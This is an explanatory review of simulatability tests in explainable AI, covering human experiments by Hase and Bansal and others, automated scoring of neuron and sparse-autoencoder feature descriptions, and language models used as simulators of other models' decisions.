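# From human simulatability experiments to automated scoring of neuron descriptions

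## The terms: simulatability, neurons, features and descriptions

Explainable AI is research aimed at making the behavior of trained machine-learning models understandable to people. A large model turns its input (a loan application, a film review, a half-finished sentence) into an output through an enormous number of small calculations, and nobody can tell from the calculations alone why it produced that output. Researchers therefore produce explanations, such as highlighted words, a few similar past cases, a short rule or a sentence of ordinary English. An explanation can be false, or accurate but unhelpful, so researchers need a way to test them.

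One common test of an explanation is to give it to a person, show them an input, and ask them to predict what the model will do with it. Since 2023, researchers who study the inner workings of language models have run a similar test on short descriptions of single components, with a language model in place of the person. Both tests assume that a good explanation lets its reader predict behavior. But a reader may also predict well because the task is easy or because the explanation gives the answers away. When does accurate prediction show that an explanation is good?

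### Simulatability

Researchers use the word simulatability for how well a reader can predict a model's behavior on new inputs, but the word once had a stricter sense. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) argued that "interpretability" had no agreed meaning and tried to separate the ideas it covered. He treated simulatability as the strictest kind of transparency: a person can contemplate the whole model at once, or can take the input and the model's parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. This definition doesn't involve explanations and depends mostly on the model's size, so Lipton concluded that a very long rule list or a deep decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. He also noted that a tree may be too big to survey as a whole while the path any one case takes through it is short enough to follow by hand, so a model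 can be simulatable in one sense but not in another.

No one can step through a modern language model by hand. *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability* (Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, 2016) uses a looser standard, counting a method as interpretable if a user can correctly and efficiently predict its results. The user only has to arrive at the same result as the model, however they get there. The paper proposes explaining a dataset by its typical examples together with some examples that the typical ones fail to cover. In a pilot study, Kim and colleagues asked people to assign new data points to groups.

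Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, turned the idea into experimental tasks. In forward simulation, people receive an explanation and an input and must predict the model's output, whether or not it is correct. For example, if a classifier of film reviews mistakes a sarcastic negative review for praise, the right answer is "positive", and a participant who judges the review for themselves answers incorrectly. In counterfactual simulation, people receive an explanation, an input and the model's output, and must say how to change the input to get a different output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, altered this second task because collecting free-form edits from people scales badly. Their participants saw the model's output on one input and predicted its output on an edited version.

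Doshi-Velez and Kim also listed an easier experiment, in which people see two explanations and pick the better one. It measures what people like. Xie, Wiegreffe and Riedl (2022), in *Calibrating Trust of Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems with Decompositional Probes*, called simulation one of the only tests with human subjects that measured how interpretable an explanation method is, rather than which explanation people preferred. They attributed its wide use to its versatility.

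### Tests with people and tests without them

Doshi-Velez and Kim describe three levels of evaluation, and simulation by people belongs to the middle one. At the most demanding level, real users do their actual task. For example, doctors diagnose patients with the model's help, and the experimenter checks whether the explanations improve the diagnoses, ideally against a baseline in which another person supplies the explanation. The middle level keeps human subjects but simplifies the task. Lay people can take part, so the pool of subjects is larger and the experiment is cheaper, and the experimenter can control the task's complexity. The third level involves no people and uses a formal quantity, such as the number of features a linear model uses, as a proxy for the quality of the explanation.

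A quantity of this last kind is a proxy for human understanding. For example, a method that yields sparser models improves interpretability only if people understand sparser models better, which a count of features cannot establish. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore thought proxies most appropriate for kinds of model that human experiments had already validated, though they made some allowance for immature methods and for cases where experiments on people would be unethical. They added that once a researcher has fixed a proxy, what remains is an optimization problem. This is convenient but also dangerous, because an optimizer will improve the proxy whether or not human understanding improves with it.

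They left open how to link the levels. They imagined a large table with real tasks as rows, explanation methods as columns, and a measured result in each cell, such as how well a decision tree of depth less than four helps doctors identify pneumonia in patients under 30. Statistical analysis of the table could then show which properties of a method predict its usefulness. They conceded that filling the table would be expensive.

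Having a language model take the simulation test in place of a person complicates this scheme. The model answers the questions a person would answer, so the experiment resembles one from the middle level, but no human takes part, which makes the result a proxy. Its resemblance to a human experiment does not validate it. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, gave language models only a description of a classification task and the class names, with no explanation. On several datasets, the models still matched more than 70 percent of the classifier's outputs.

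### Neurons, features and their descriptions

The tests so far concern a model's decisions, but the newer, automated ones mostly concern its parts. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, every layer computes a long list of numbers. A neuron is one position in such a list. The number at that position for a given token is the neuron's activation, and researchers say the neuron fires when its activation is clearly above zero.

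Many neurons fire on several unrelated things, which makes them hard to describe. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to get around this by rewriting the model's internal state as a combination of a few active features out of a very large stock. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used a version that works as follows. Let x be the internal state at one token, a vector of d numbers. The autoencoder computes

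z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre))

where z has n entries, usually many more than d, and TopK keeps the k largest and sets the others to zero. It then rebuilds the state as

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

and training adjusts the matrices W_enc and W_dec and the vector b_pre to make the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² as small as possible. Each entry of z is a feature, and its value at a token is that feature's activation. Each feature also has its own column in W_dec, a direction which it adds to the rebuilt state in proportion to its activation. The word unit covers neurons and features alike.

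The largest autoencoder that Gao and colleagues trained has 16 million features and reconstructs the internal state of GPT-4 imperfectly. When they substituted the reconstruction for the real state, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its computing budget. Accurate reconstruction also doesn't guarantee meaningful features. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide autoencoder with one active feature per token could reconstruct every state perfectly and have no interesting structure. Judging whether features are meaningful therefore requires looking at what they respond to.

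Nobody can do that by hand for millions of them, so researchers use a language model, called the explainer. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, described one way of doing this in July 2024. The explainer receives several texts in which a feature fired, with the tokens that activated it marked. It then writes a description, which is a short statement in natural language of what the unit responds to. In one example, the marked passages are "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", and a good description would be something like "idioms".

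Descriptions go wrong in two directions, and a feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't" shows both. (EleutherAI adapted the example from Gao and colleagues, whose version has "can't" for "won't".) An explainer might write "the word 'stop'", which is too broad, or "'stop' after 'don't'", which is too narrow. Four invented sentences are enough to tell the descriptions apart:

| Text | Does the feature fire on "stop"? | Prediction from "the word 'stop'" | Prediction from "'stop' after 'don't'" |
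|---|---|---|---|
| Please don't stop singing | yes | yes | yes |
| The rain won't stop | yes | yes | no |
| We met at the bus stop | no | yes | no |
| They had to stop the car | no | yes | no |

EleutherAI treats a description as a classifier that predicts whether the unit fires on a given text. Recall is the share of real firings that the classifier predicts, and precision is the share of predicted firings that are real. Here the broad description has perfect recall and a precision of one half, while the narrow one has perfect precision and a recall of one half.

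Without the last two rows, the broad description makes no mistakes. A real test can easily lack such rows. Most randomly chosen text doesn't contain the word "stop", so a test built from texts where the feature fires plus some random ones may contain hardly any "stop" without a "don't" or a "won't" before it. In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced a score for neuron descriptions in which a language model predicts the activation at each token. Gao and colleagues argued that this score has the same problem because it depends disproportionately on recall, so a description that covers every "stop" does well. They expected the problem to grow with the size of autoencoders, since larger ones have more specific features.

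### Convincing a reader and being true of the model

The broad description of the "stop" feature is also quite convincing. Anyone who read ten texts in which the feature fired would find "stop" in all of them and might well accept the description. Such a description can be plausible without being faithful, a distinction that Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insisted on in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's actual reasoning. In that situation, an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst outcome.

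Better performance by users does not show which kind of explanation they had. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights parts of a text to explain a model's answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is correct and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users would come to trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights are designed to have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

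Forward simulation is open to a similar doubt, at least as a test of faithfulness. If a reader follows an explanation carefully and predicts outputs that differ from the model's, that counts against the explanation. Success is harder to interpret, because it shows only that this reader can use the explanation to reproduce the model's outputs on these items. Drawing conclusions about the model's reasoning requires what Jacovi and Goldberg call the model assumption, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. They named the assumption to make it explicit and left its validity for later work. It is doubtful as a general rule, if only because a person can learn to anticipate a model's answers from regularities that play no part in its computation.

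The gap is narrower for descriptions of units. "Fires on 'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'" is a claim about when a feature fires, and predicting its firing on a wide enough range of texts tests that claim directly. Such predictions don't test what the feature does to the model's output. EleutherAI found a feature that fired on assorted function words and punctuation marks, with no pattern that the explainer could find, but that made the model more likely to produce "she" and "her" next. A description of the texts that activate it would leave out this effect, the only intelligible thing about it.

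### The six parts of a simulation test

Every simulation test has a reader, a thing predicted, test items, controls, a score and a purpose. A weakness in any of them can mean that good predictions are not evidence of a good explanation. The reader may be an undergraduate, a doctor or a language model, and a reader who could work out the answer unaided learns little from the explanation. The thing predicted may be a class label, the model's response to an edited input, or the activation of one feature at one token. Test items are the inputs on which the reader makes predictions, and they need to include cases that would expose a wrong explanation, as the bus stop exposes the broad description. Hase and Bansal kept test items separate from the inputs that participants saw explained, because many explanations nearly state the output.

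Controls establish how well the same reader does with no explanation, or with an explanation of something else. The score turns predictions into a number, and the choice of score determines which mistakes lower that number. If the score is recall alone, the broad description of the "stop" feature is flawless. The purpose is what the researcher wants the result to support. Doshi-Velez and Kim asked that a study's claim match its type of evaluation. An engineer picking out a few hundred promising features from several million can use a score that is easy to compute but sometimes wrong, whereas a claim that people understand what a feature responds to needs evidence from people.

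## How human forward-simulation experiments were designed and what they found

Between 2018 and 2021, several research groups ran simulation experiments to test whether explanations help people predict a model's outputs. Some showed an explanation next to the item a participant had to predict, and some let participants skip items they found hard. These choices can raise accuracy without participants learning anything about the model, and Hase and Bansal designed their 2020 experiment to avoid them.

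### Two early designs

In the simplest design, the explanation is the whole model. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, asked people to apply decision sets, which are lists of if-then rules. They wrote the rules by hand, about aliens, so that participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. One rule, for example, recommends dairy or vegetables for an alien that is calm, or that is grumpy on a rainy day. Participants saw the rules and a description of an alien, and worked out what the system would recommend. The researchers recruited 900 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and analyzed the 367 who passed the practice questions and spent no more than five minutes on any item. Longer or more complicated rules had no significant effect on accuracy, but they slowed people down. Newly defined concepts added around 20 seconds to an answer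 and longer rule sets around 10, while repeating the same terms in more rules added a few seconds at most.

These numbers are useful to someone deciding how to simplify a rule-based model. Because participants could see the entire model, the experiments didn't test whether an explanation can reveal the behavior of a model that people can't inspect.

Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018), in *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, tested how well people could predict the behavior of a neural network that answers questions about photographs. Each of 280 Mechanical Turk workers saw 100 images, all with the same question, such as "Is it raining?". Some workers predicted whether the network would answer correctly, and others predicted its exact answer. During the first 50 images, some workers were told after each guess what the network had done. The remaining 50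 images were the test. This feedback alone raised workers' accuracy in predicting exact answers from 21.27 to 51.11 percent, because they learned the network's habits, such as its tendency to answer "no" to the rain question whatever the picture showed.

The researchers tested heat maps of the image regions and words the network attended to, and a bar chart of its confidence in its five most likely answers, with the answers themselves left off. None of these explanations produced a statistically significant gain in how well people predicted the network's behavior, with or without feedback. When the researchers tried the task themselves, they found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that weren't there.

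### Hase and Bansal's procedure

Hase and Bansal used two classifiers. One labels an excerpt from a film review as positive or negative, and the other predicts from a table of personal attributes whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, since some of the explanations involve probabilities. The researchers excluded two students who failed a screening test and one who finished suspiciously fast. Ten students returned for a second session with a different dataset and kind of explanation, which brought the total to 39 tests and 2,166 predictions.

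The forward test went as follows:

1. Participants studied 16 examples, each with its true label and the classifier's output.
2. They predicted the classifier's output on 16 or 32 new inputs, without looking back at the examples.
3. They studied the same 16 examples again, this time with an explanation of each output.
4. They predicted the outputs on the same new inputs as before.

The result is the change in accuracy between the two rounds of prediction. A participant who gets 20 of 32 right before the explanations and 24 afterwards has gained 12.5 percentage points. Because the examples and the test inputs stayed the same, Hase and Bansal attributed any gain to the explanations.

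In the counterfactual test, participants predicted the classifier's output on the same edited inputs in two rounds. In both rounds they saw the original input, its true label and the classifier's output, and in the second they also saw an explanation of that output. A program made the edits by swapping up to five words in a review for similar ones, or by changing one to three attributes in a person's record. It generated 10,000 candidates for each input and picked at random from those that produced the required output. Half of the chosen edits left the output unchanged, so participants gained nothing by repeating the original output. Many of the edited reviews read oddly, which Hase and Bansal accepted because a classifier also produces outputs for odd inputs. Participants in *Rules or Weights?* (2026) made the edits themselves, which is practical for tables because an edit is one changed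 value.

### Five explanation methods and their results

One item from the counterfactual test shows what the participants had to work with. The classifier had labeled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. The edited version was "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", and the classifier labeled it negative. Each student saw one of five kinds of explanation:

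- LIME approximates the classifier near one input by a weighted sum of a few features. Here it listed five words with weights below 0.04 in size, next to a baseline of 0.91, so nothing suggested that changing three of those words would flip the output.
- Anchor looks for a condition that, when it holds, almost guarantees the same output. It gave the single word "bittersweet", which no longer applies once the edit has removed that word.
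- Prototype is a modified classifier that gives an input the label of the most similar stored case, and it shows that case to the user. It displayed a review of another film and marked no words as important.
- Decision Boundary edits the input step by step until the output flips. It ended at a sentence containing "sappy", and participants had to guess whether the "teary" sentence was similar enough to flip as well.
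- Composite combined the other four.

With explanations, students made only 7 correct predictions out of 13 on this item, and no method improved on its first-round accuracy. Students did better on other items. On another review, 5 of 6 predictions were correct after LIME or Prototype explanations, up from 3 of 6.

Hase and Bansal reported the overall results twice, grouped by dataset and by test. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with the p-value in parentheses. (A p-value is the probability of seeing a change at least this large if the explanations had no effect.)

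| Method | Film reviews | Income records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy before explanations | 62.67 | 70.74 | 69.71 | 63.13 |
| LIME | +0.99 (.834) | +11.25 (.014) | +5.70 (.197) | +5.25 (.309) |
| Anchor | +1.71 (.704) | +5.01 (.234) | +0.86 (.869) | +5.66 (.140) |
| Prototype | +3.68 (.421) | +1.68 (.711) | −2.64 (.566) | +9.53 (.032) |
| Decision Boundary | −1.93 (.756) | +5.27 (.271) | −0.92 (.876) | +2.48 (.667) |
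| Composite | +3.80 (.486) | +0.33 (.952) | −2.07 (.618) | +7.36 (.122) |

Two of the twenty changes pass the usual .05 threshold: LIME on income records and Prototype in the counterfactual test. Twenty comparisons at that threshold would produce one false positive on average even if no explanation had any effect, so neither result is very secure. The other eighteen changes are statistically indistinguishable from zero, but useful effects remain possible. Each pairing of a method with a dataset had about four tests, and the 95 percent intervals extend roughly 8 to 13 points on either side of the estimates. Composite explanations of film reviews, for example, could have lowered accuracy by 7 points or raised it by 15. Hase and Bansal urged caution for the same reason.

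### Four safeguards and the false results they prevent

Hase and Bansal claimed to be the first to combine four design choices, each of which removes one way a useless explanation could look useful.

Hase and Bansal kept the explained examples apart from the test items because an explanation can give away the output. LIME's explanations, for instance, include an estimate of it. Chandrasekaran and colleagues displayed explanations beside the test images in most of their conditions. They found no gain, so this can't have created a false positive, but a gain would have been hard to interpret. A drawback of the separation is that participants in Hase and Bansal's forward test had to remember what they had learned from 16 examples, which some said was difficult.

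Hase and Bansal showed people the same examples with and without explanations and compared the results. This control matters because people learn from examples alone, as the rise from 21 to 51 percent in the photograph experiment shows. An experimenter who gave people both feedback and explanations, and compared them with newcomers, would have wrongly credited the explanations with those 30 points. Hase and Bansal wrote that no earlier evaluation had included this control, which seems too strong, because Chandrasekaran and colleagues had a group that received feedback without explanations. Hase and Bansal's control was stricter, though, because the same person saw the examples both ways.

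Hase and Bansal used equal numbers of correct and incorrect classifier outputs for each class. Their review classifier is about 81 percent accurate, so on ordinary reviews a participant who ignored it and judged each review correctly would match its output 81 percent of the time. An explanation that helped people judge reviews, say by pointing out the sarcastic word, would then seem to help them predict the classifier. With balanced items, a perfect judge of reviews scores only 50 percent. Some later studies have not balanced their items. The forward test in *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) used 20 texts from each of two datasets on which every method was 80 to 90 percent accurate, so someone who knew the right labels would have scored at least 80 percent without reading an explanation. The disadvantage of balancing is that participants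 see a classifier that is wrong half the time, far more often than its users would.

Finally, they required a prediction on every item. Anchor's developers had earlier tested their method and LIME on 26 students who were allowed to answer "I don't know", and had computed accuracy only over the items each student attempted. On the income data, students who had seen one Anchor explanation were right every time but attempted only 43 percent of the items. Students who had seen one LIME explanation attempted 89 percent and got 68 percent of those right. Over all items, students got roughly 43 percent right with Anchor and 61 percent with LIME, which reverses the ranking. The developers let students skip items because it is useful to know when an explanation doesn't apply, but a score that ignores skipped items favors explanations that apply to few items.

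### Ratings against measured help

Asking people whether an explanation is good would be much easier than testing whether it helps them predict a system's output. Hase and Bansal also asked students to rate from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". LIME and Composite got the highest average ratings on both datasets. On income records, LIME was rated 5.36 and had the largest gain in prediction accuracy in the study, while Composite was rated 5.10 and had the smallest gain on that dataset, a third of a percentage point.

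Hase and Bansal then checked whether a student who rated an explanation highly was more likely to predict correctly on that item in the counterfactual test. On film reviews, moving from a rating of 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. On income records, the range was −2.6 to +5.3. Both ranges include zero. As they noted, this doesn't prove that ratings and accuracy are unrelated, but it gives no support for using ratings in place of the test.

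Lage and colleagues asked participants to rate how easy each set of rules was to use. The ratings closely followed response times, but not accuracy. The link with response times is ambiguous, because workers paid by the task earn more per hour on quick items and may like them for that reason. Quite possibly, people's ratings mostly reflect how much effort an explanation takes.

### Letting participants experiment on the model

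One explanation for the weak results is that 16 examples are too few to learn from. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) gave people far more. Their classifiers labeled hotel reviews as genuine or fake. People are right only about 60 percent of the time on this task and the classifiers almost 90 percent, so participants had few reliable opinions of their own to rely on. Each of the 173 participants guessed the classifier's output on a review and then saw the output. They then had three minutes to edit the review to lower the classifier's confidence, which updated as they typed. In the groups with explanations, colored highlights showed which words mattered. Over 20 training and 10 test reviews, a typical participant saw the classifier's response to about 225 different texts. A test review without highlights followed every two training reviews, so memory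 was less of a problem than in Hase and Bansal's study.

One of the classifiers was linear, meaning it adds up a fixed weight for each word. The highlights therefore show exactly how each word counts, and many researchers consider linear models inherently interpretable. Participants who saw the weights predicted the classifier's output only 54.5 percent of the time, against 53.1 percent for those who saw no explanation, a difference well within the margin of error. For the other classifier, a neural network called BERT, the control group predicted correctly 57.1 percent of the time, compared with 56.4 percent for the group shown LIME highlights and 56.6 percent for the group shown highlights from another method, integrated gradients.

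The editing task produced different results. The researchers trained a linear model to imitate BERT and showed one group that model's highlights and the 20 words that counted most towards each label. In the test phase, without these aids, that group flipped BERT's output on 31.6 percent of the reviews, compared with 12.4 percent for the control group. But the group predicted BERT's output no better than the controls did (55.7 percent). For the linear classifier, the weights improved test-phase editing only slightly, by about 3 points of confidence. Arora and colleagues call this gain statistically significant in their text, but the p-value in their regression table is between .05 and .1.

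So people can learn something real about a model that a forward test does not detect. Arora and colleagues suggest that participants learned a few associations between words and outputs, but not how all the associations in a review add up. Knowing a few is enough to push the output in a chosen direction, but predicting the output requires knowing their combined effect. This makes the forward test demanding, so a null result on it is weaker evidence against an explanation than it first seems.

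### Usefulness in three practical scenarios

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) ran the largest of these experiments, with 1,150 participants, in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. They objected to two features of an earlier design that matches Hase and Bansal's. In that design, participants saw the true labels during learning, which are unnecessary for predicting a model and may bias people. Participants also always predicted first without explanations and then with them, so some of the gain could come from practice.

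Practice could explain part of Hase and Bansal's results. In their counterfactual test, all five methods show a gain, averaging about 6 points, which is the pattern practice would produce. Practice explains less in the forward test, where the average change is close to zero, and it can't explain why LIME did better than the other methods on the same income records.

Colin and colleagues gave each participant only one condition. In each of three sessions, participants studied 5 images with the classifier's output and then predicted its output on 7 new images, with no explanation in view. They could look back at the training images, which spared their memory. One group saw no explanations. Another saw heat maps that marked eye-catching regions of the image and had no connection to the classifier, in case any colorful picture makes people pay more attention. Six more groups saw heat maps from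 six explanation methods. The score for a method after K training images is

Utility-K = (accuracy of people trained with explanations) / (accuracy of people trained without them)

and the researchers combined its values over the three sessions into a single Utility score. A score of 1 means that the explanations made no difference.

Each scenario represented a different reason to want an explanation. In the first, a classifier told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass, and participants had to discover this bias. In the second, a classifier distinguished two families of plants by their leaves, which untrained people can't do by shape alone, and participants had to learn its strategy. In the third, a standard image classifier often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and participants had to understand its failures. The researchers used equal numbers of correct and incorrect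 outputs for the dogs and the foxes. They didn't control for prior knowledge in the leaf scenario because they expected lay people to have none. Asterisks mark scores significantly above those of the group without explanations.

| Heat map | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
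| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

Grad-CAM did best on the biased classifier, where its users reached 84.1 percent accuracy in the last session, against 62.9 percent without explanations, plausibly because a heat map that highlights the snow shows users what the classifier relies on. Saliency was among the worst methods in that scenario but tied for the best on leaves. No method helped with the foxes.

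Colin and colleagues think no method helped users with the foxes because a heat map shows which parts of an image the classifier relies on, but not which properties of those parts matter. If it highlights the ears of both species, the user still doesn't know what about the ears distinguishes them. They found that methods were less useful the more alike the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. This is a correlation across three datasets, so their explanation is plausible but not established.

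The study also compared Utility with a common automatic measure of faithfulness, which removes the pixels that a heat map marks as important and records how far the classifier's score falls. Methods that did well on this measure were no more useful to people, and if anything slightly less. Researchers had been using the measure to decide which methods were improving, without checking whether it matched how useful the methods were to people.

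### What a positive result supports

A gain in one of these experiments is specific to the participants, the model whose behavior they predicted and the task they were given. The participants were often a select group. Lage and colleagues excluded more than half of their recruits, and Hase and Bansal wanted students with some technical training. Colin and colleagues acknowledged that their score does not account for expertise, and that the best explanation for a novice may not be the best for an expert. Gains also varied between models. LIME's gain was 11 points on one of Hase and Bansal's classifiers and 1 point on the other. Changing the task can reverse the result, as it did for Saliency and for the highlights in the hotel-review study.

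*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) reports a preregistered forward-simulation study. It treats being able to predict a model as a minimal requirement and notes that success on such a test does not necessarily carry over to decisions that a person and an AI system make together.

In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), participants predicted an agent's next action, read an explanation and then predicted the action again. They did significantly better with explanations written by a language model than with none, and about as well as with explanations written by human experts. But everyone made the unexplained prediction first and had the explanation for the second, so some of the gain may have come from practice and from anything the explanation revealed about the next action.

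Xie and colleagues obtained a positive result under stricter conditions. They studied a system that answers questions requiring two steps, such as the year in which the band that sang a certain song was formed. Each explanation consisted of two easier sub-questions and the system's answers to them, and participants judged whether the system had answered the main question correctly. The system had answered half of the 100 questions correctly, and each of the 50 participants saw every condition but never the same question twice. Participants were 58.17 percent accurate when they saw only the question and the system's answer, and 63.50 percent accurate when they also saw the sub-questions and their answers. Showing the sub-questions without their answers did not improve accuracy.

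Those five points support only the claim that English-speaking crowdworkers in the United States could judge somewhat better whether one particular system had answered a two-step question correctly once they saw how it handled the steps. A researcher would need a different experiment to claim that the same explanations would help a doctor, or that they reveal how the system reached its answer.

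## Language models as readers of explanations of a model's decisions

Hase and Bansal's experiment was too small to settle whether most of their explanations helped, and larger studies with people are too slow and expensive to run for every new explanation method. From 2020, several research groups kept the task but replaced the participants with a language model. The language model reads the explanations and predicts another model's decisions, such as the label that model gives a film review or its answer to a yes/no question.

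This works only if the language model draws roughly the same conclusions from an explanation as a person would. The groups had different reasons for expecting that, and some did not compare the language model's predictions with people's.

### Explanations that give away the answer

A language model can write a sentence to explain its own answer. Researchers used to judge these explanations mostly by their similarity to one written by a person, which is misleading when the model answers incorrectly. If the right answer is A and the model chose B, an explanation arguing for A scores higher than one arguing for B because it is closer to the human explanation, even though it doesn't explain why the model chose B. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, proposed a simulation test instead.

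Their simulator was T5-Base, a small general-purpose language model, which they trained to predict the outputs of the model under study. The tasks were multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge and judgments of how two sentences relate. During training they randomly hid either the question or the explanation, so the trained simulator could predict each output from the two together or from either one alone.

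The third prediction detects label leakage, which occurs when an explanation gives away the output. One question in the data asks what runners who push themselves too hard are prone to, and the explanation is that they are likely to be exhausted. A reader can pick "exhaustion" from that without seeing the question. Leakage doesn't make an explanation bad. By T5's estimate, people's own explanations leaked about 85 percent of the time in one dataset and 97 percent in the other. But it does make a simulator's accuracy a poor measure of what else the explanation contains. Hase and colleagues therefore split the items by leakage and computed

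LAS₀ = average of (1[ŷ | x, ê] − 1[ŷ | x]) over items whose explanation does not leak

LAS₁ = the same average over items whose explanation leaks

LAS = (LAS₀ + LAS₁) / 2

Here x is the question, ŷ the model's output and ê its explanation. The term 1[ŷ | x, ê] is 1 if the simulator predicts the output correctly from the question and explanation and 0 otherwise, and 1[ŷ | x] is defined the same way for a simulator given only the question.

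In an invented example, 90 of 100 explanations leak. From the questions alone, the simulator is right on 60 of the 90 and on 6 of the other 10. With the explanations, it is right on 88 of the 90 and 5 of the 10, so its overall accuracy rises 27 points, from 66 to 93 percent. But the gain is about 31 points (28/90) on the leaking explanations (LAS₁) and −10 points on the others (LAS₀), so LAS, the average of the two, is only about 11 points.

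Because of the adjustment, ten items determine half the score in this example, so changing one prediction among them moves LAS by 5 points. The adjustment also leaves some leakage in the score. An explanation consisting only of the words "the answer is exhaustion" is in the leaking group, but it still raises LAS₁ whenever the simulator had guessed wrong from the question alone.

Hase and colleagues used a model as the simulator because it could process large datasets with uniform quality and because they could train explanation writers against it. When they did so, with a penalty for leaking, LAS improved in some settings. Doshi-Velez and Kim had warned about this kind of optimization, so it matters how well T5 stands in for a person. Hase and colleagues checked this in two ways. They took the simulator's place themselves, which is a direct comparison, though people who designed a score are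 not typical readers. They also had Mechanical Turk workers rate the explanations. Ratings are weaker evidence, since in Hase and Bansal's study they gave little indication of whether an explanation helped.

### Students trained on explanations

A simpler protection against leakage is to show no explanations with the test items, as Hase and Bansal had done with people. Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, applied the same rule to machine readers. In their framework a student model learns to imitate a teacher model from examples of the teacher's outputs. One version of the student learns from inputs and outputs alone. Another also receives an explanation of each output, in the form of marks on the words that an explanation method considers important. Both then predict the teacher's outputs on new inputs, without explanations. If A is the share of new inputs on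 which student and teacher agree, the explanations are worth

A(student trained with explanations) − A(student trained without them)

The true labels are not used. The test inputs have no explanations, so an explanation method gains nothing by encoding the output in its explanations, for example by marking the first word when the output is 0 and the second word when it is 1.

Pruthi and colleagues preferred machine students because they can learn from thousands of examples. Hase and Bansal's participants saw only 16 or 32, which Pruthi and colleagues blamed for the lack of significant differences between methods. They also suspected that people's preconceptions interfere with simulating a model. These are good reasons to expect cleaner statistics, but they don't show that a machine and a person learn the same things from marked words. Pruthi and colleagues recognized, for example, that an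 "explanation" consisting of all the teacher's parameters would produce a perfect student but be useless to a person. They therefore allowed only formats that people can read, and used students with a variety of architectures.

They first tested whether a student could learn from human explanations. People had labeled film reviews and marked the passages that supported each label. The student either learned to predict these marks as an extra task or trained with a penalty that pushed its attention towards the marked words. The table gives its accuracy in percent.

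| Training reviews | No marks | Marks as an extra task | Attention pushed to marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 75.5 | 75.2 | 81.5 |
| 900 | 79.0 | 80.0 | 83.1 |
| 1,200 | 81.1 | 82.5 | 84.0 |

With 600 reviews, the same marks added 6 points or nothing, depending on how the student used them. This framework therefore measures an explanation's value only to a particular kind of student, a limitation that Pruthi and colleagues acknowledged. But they found moderate to high agreement between the rankings that different students produced.

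Among seven methods for marking important words, attention-based explanations and integrated gradients helped student models most, and LIME and plain gradients helped least. Highlights from integrated gradients had not helped the people in Arora and colleagues' hotel-review study. The tasks differ, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but a student model can benefit from a format that does not help human readers.

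### A benchmark with a control group

By 2023, researchers could prompt a language model to act as the simulator, with no training. In *ALMANACS*, Mills, Su and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 this way to compare explanation methods on a common set of questions. The questions cover twelve safety-related topics, such as moral dilemmas, hiring decisions and harmful requests. Each comes from a template with five blanks. Some of the phrases that fill the blanks appear only in the test questions, so a predictor can't rely on familiar cases alone.

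Mills and colleagues also chose questions with no objectively correct answer, so that an explanation could not help simply by teaching the right answers. A calculus lesson, for example, would help anyone predict a competent model's answers to calculus questions, even if whoever wrote the lesson knew nothing about the model. A similar problem led Hase and Bansal to balance correct and incorrect outputs.

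For each test question, Mills and colleagues gave GPT-4 the ten most similar training questions, each with the studied model's probability of answering "yes" and an explanation of that answer. GPT-4 then estimated the model's probability of answering "yes" to the test question, which came with no explanation. The control was the same prompt without explanations. The four kinds of explanation were a similar question that the model answered differently, the model's own step-by-step account of its answer, and important words marked using either attention or integrated gradients. The studied models were two small open ones, Flan-Alpaca and Vicuna.

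No method beat the control on average across the topics, but on single topics some methods lowered the error and some raised it. On harmful requests, the contrasting questions cut GPT-4's error in predicting Vicuna from 0.11 to 0.08 (measured as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between predicted and actual probabilities, which is 0 for a perfect prediction). On hiring decisions, Vicuna's own accounts of its answers raised the error from 0.10 to 0.13. In some cases GPT-4 was not the best predictor. On Vicuna's moral dilemmas, a logistic regression without any explanations had an error of 0.06, against 0.08 for GPT-4 without explanations.

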